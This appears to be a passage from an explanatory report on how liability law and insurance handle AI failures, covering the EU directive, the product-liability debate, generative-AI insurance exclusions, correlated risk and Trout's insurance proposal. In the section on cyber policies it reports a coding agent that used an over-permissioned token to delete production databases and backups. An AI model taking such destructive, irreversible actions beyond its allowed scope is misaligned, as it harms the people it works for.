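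The directive also prevents companies from using contracts to limit what they owe an injured person. But it compensates only people, not businesses, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and loss of personal data. A deployer that loses money because of a faulty model still depends on its contract. A passenger in Moffatt's position, whose loss was purely financial, would also depend on a contract. It is unclear how courts will treat bad advice from a chatbot, because the directive counts software, but not information, as a product.

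### Whether liability is worth its cost

In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue that lawsuits over widely sold products are expensive and may add little. Manufacturers already lose customers when something goes wrong, regulators often set safety standards, and many victims have insurance to pay for their injuries. Lawyers and administration cost roughly a dollar for every dollar that victims receive. Polinsky and Shavell found little evidence that liability had made small aircraft, cars or the vaccine for diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough safer.

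Suppose a product does $100 million of harm a year, and victims recover $30 million in lawsuits that cost another $30 million to litigate. The damages only transfer money, so for safety alone the lawsuits are worth having if they prevent more than $30 million of harm a year. They probably don't prevent that much if fear of losing customers has already led the company to remove most of the faults it could afford to fix.

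Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) replied in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* that Polinsky and Shavell had too little evidence to conclude that liability doesn't improve safety, and that markets and regulators often fail to protect people. Customers can avoid a dangerous product only if they know it is dangerous, and lawsuits are one way they find out. Goldberg and Zipursky also objected to judging the law only by its costs and benefits, because people have a right to hold whoever wronged them to account. Polinsky and Shavell answered that their critics hadn't shown that the benefits exceeded the costs.

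The case against liability is weaker for AI than for cars. Buyers can't easily judge how reliable a model is, the first safety rules are new, and many of the people it could hurt aren't customers. For example, an organisation whose computers are broken into by another firm's agent may have no business to withdraw from the provider. Polinsky and Shavell may still be right that a lawsuit would add little when a customer notices a mistake and can switch products. If so, liability would be most useful for harm to people who aren't customers and for faults that customers wouldn't otherwise hear about.

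### What insurers stopped covering

Companies usually buy insurance against claims for damages, and until recently most policies didn't mention AI. An ordinary liability policy might therefore cover a chatbot's mistake without the insurer having priced it. That began to change in January 2026, when ISO, which writes standard wording for most American commercial insurers, introduced three forms that exclude generative AI:

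- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation.
- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 is for policies that cover a company's products and finished work, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*.

Jones Day's *A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) notes that insurers don't have to use these exclusion forms and that many AI losses still fall under existing policies. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that by mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states. A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion but doesn't show how many customers' policies include it. AIG, for example, asked for permission to use exclusions but said it had no plans to do so. W. R. Berkley proposed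 much broader wording that would exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI.

Cyber insurance policies, by contrast, have new wording that confirms cover for security failures that AI causes and for some deepfake frauds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). But the limits can be low, and a company with $5 million of cover might have only $500,000 for an AI claim.

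Cyber policies also tend to be written for losses caused by an intruder. In April 2026, a coding agent at the software company PocketOS used an access token with too many permissions to delete the production databases and their backups. Nobody had broken in, so a cyber policy might not pay for a loss like this. Some policies written for AI may cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, or exclude systems whose decisions the customer can't explain.

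An insurance exclusion leaves the deployer to pay for its own failures, which should make it more careful. In Tsoy's model, this would raise b, and deployers would invest more in safety or stop using AI. But an exclusion that applies to all generative AI doesn't reward a deployer for choosing a more reliable model. If the deployer is too small to pay damages, its victims may recover less than if it were insured.

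### Which failures insurers can price

Insurance works best when customers' losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 deployers, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million. Its expected payout is $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, the total will usually be within about $20 million of that, so the insurer can charge a little over $10,000 per policy and be fairly sure of covering its claims.

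If all 10,000 deployers use the same model, one fault could hit all of them at once. In the extreme case, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average is still $100 million a year, but the insurer must now keep $10 billion available, and investors expect a return on that money. If they wanted an extra 5% a year, the price of each policy would rise from about $10,000 to about $60,000.

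Kevin Kalinich, of the insurance broker Aon, told the *Financial Times* that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company, but not 10,000 related claims from one provider's mistake. Some insurers therefore exclude failures that affect many customers at once. They may cover a deployer's own mistakes but not a shared fault in the provider's model, which the provider rather than the deployer could have prevented.

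Insurers can set premiums by testing the system when losses are small and mostly independent. Suppose an agent makes payments and each failure would cost $10,000. About 300 test runs without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the expected loss was less than $100 per task, and about 3,000 would lower that limit to $10. A lower premium would then reward the deployer for reliability before any failure had occurred, rather than after customers had noticed one and traced it.

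This depends on the tests resembling real work, which they often don't. Rare disasters are even harder to assess, because no insurer can run enough tests to see one and there are few past losses to learn from.

### When insurance makes firms more careful

Insurance can also make a firm less careful, because somebody else pays when things go wrong. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, sets out two conditions under which the benefits should outweigh this moral hazard: firms must be taking too little care to begin with, and insurers must be able and willing to make them take more.

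Firms may take too little care because they are racing their rivals, expect a government rescue, are overconfident, or couldn't pay for all the harm they might cause. Suppose a firm worth $10 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and $200 million of testing would halve that chance. The testing would prevent $500 million of expected harm. But the firm can't lose more than it has, so the testing would reduce its owners' expected losses by only $50 million, and the firm won't pay for it.

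Suppose the firm had to buy insurance for the full $100 billion, at a price equal to the expected loss. Testing would cut its premium from $1 billion to $500 million, so the tests would now be worth the money. But if the insurer charged every firm the same premium, testing would save the owners nothing on it, and the firm would be even less likely to test.

Insurers can use several methods to prevent this:

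- charging riskier firms more;
- making the firm pay part of each loss;
- inspecting the firm and refusing cover unless it follows certain safety practices;
- paying for research into safer methods.

Mitchell and Maloney found that higher insurance premiums made up a large part of the penalty for airlines at fault in a crash, so charging riskier firms more can affect their incentives.

But insurers don't always use these methods well. Trout cites cases in which they underpriced policies to win customers, or encouraged firms to hide information and to complete safety checklists that changed nothing. How well insurance works also depends on the kind of risk, the insured firm, the insurer, and how insurers compete.

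Trout expects insurance to improve safety least for small risks and for accidents that harm a firm's own customers, since the prospect of losing those customers already gives the firm a reason to be careful. Insurance should help most with catastrophes that hurt outsiders, but insurers are least willing to cover those, so Trout doesn't expect the market to solve the problem on its own.

The insurance limits available to AI developers are small. The reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times, while insurers that specialise in AI put the largest developers' potential liabilities in the tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. These insurers benefit from making the risk sound large, but $50 million is still about 0.004% of what Anthropic was worth on its first day of trading, so changes in the price of such a policy would hardly affect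 what the company builds. The policy may be more useful as a sign to regulators and investors that an outsider has tested the system.

Trout proposes that governments require the major developers to insure against catastrophes, but not routine failures. Ideally, one specialised insurer would cover them all, as a mutual that the developers own together. Each developer would then help pay for the others' disasters, and so would have a reason to want the others inspected. Without competitors, the insurer would also not be under pressure to win business by charging too little. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer it owned alone, because the developer would still be carrying its own risk.

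Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up that could benefit if more developers bought cover, though it didn't fund the research. The proposal also depends on pricing catastrophes that haven't happened. If the insurer couldn't tell which developer was more likely to cause one, it would have to charge them similar premiums, so a developer would save little by holding back a risky model.
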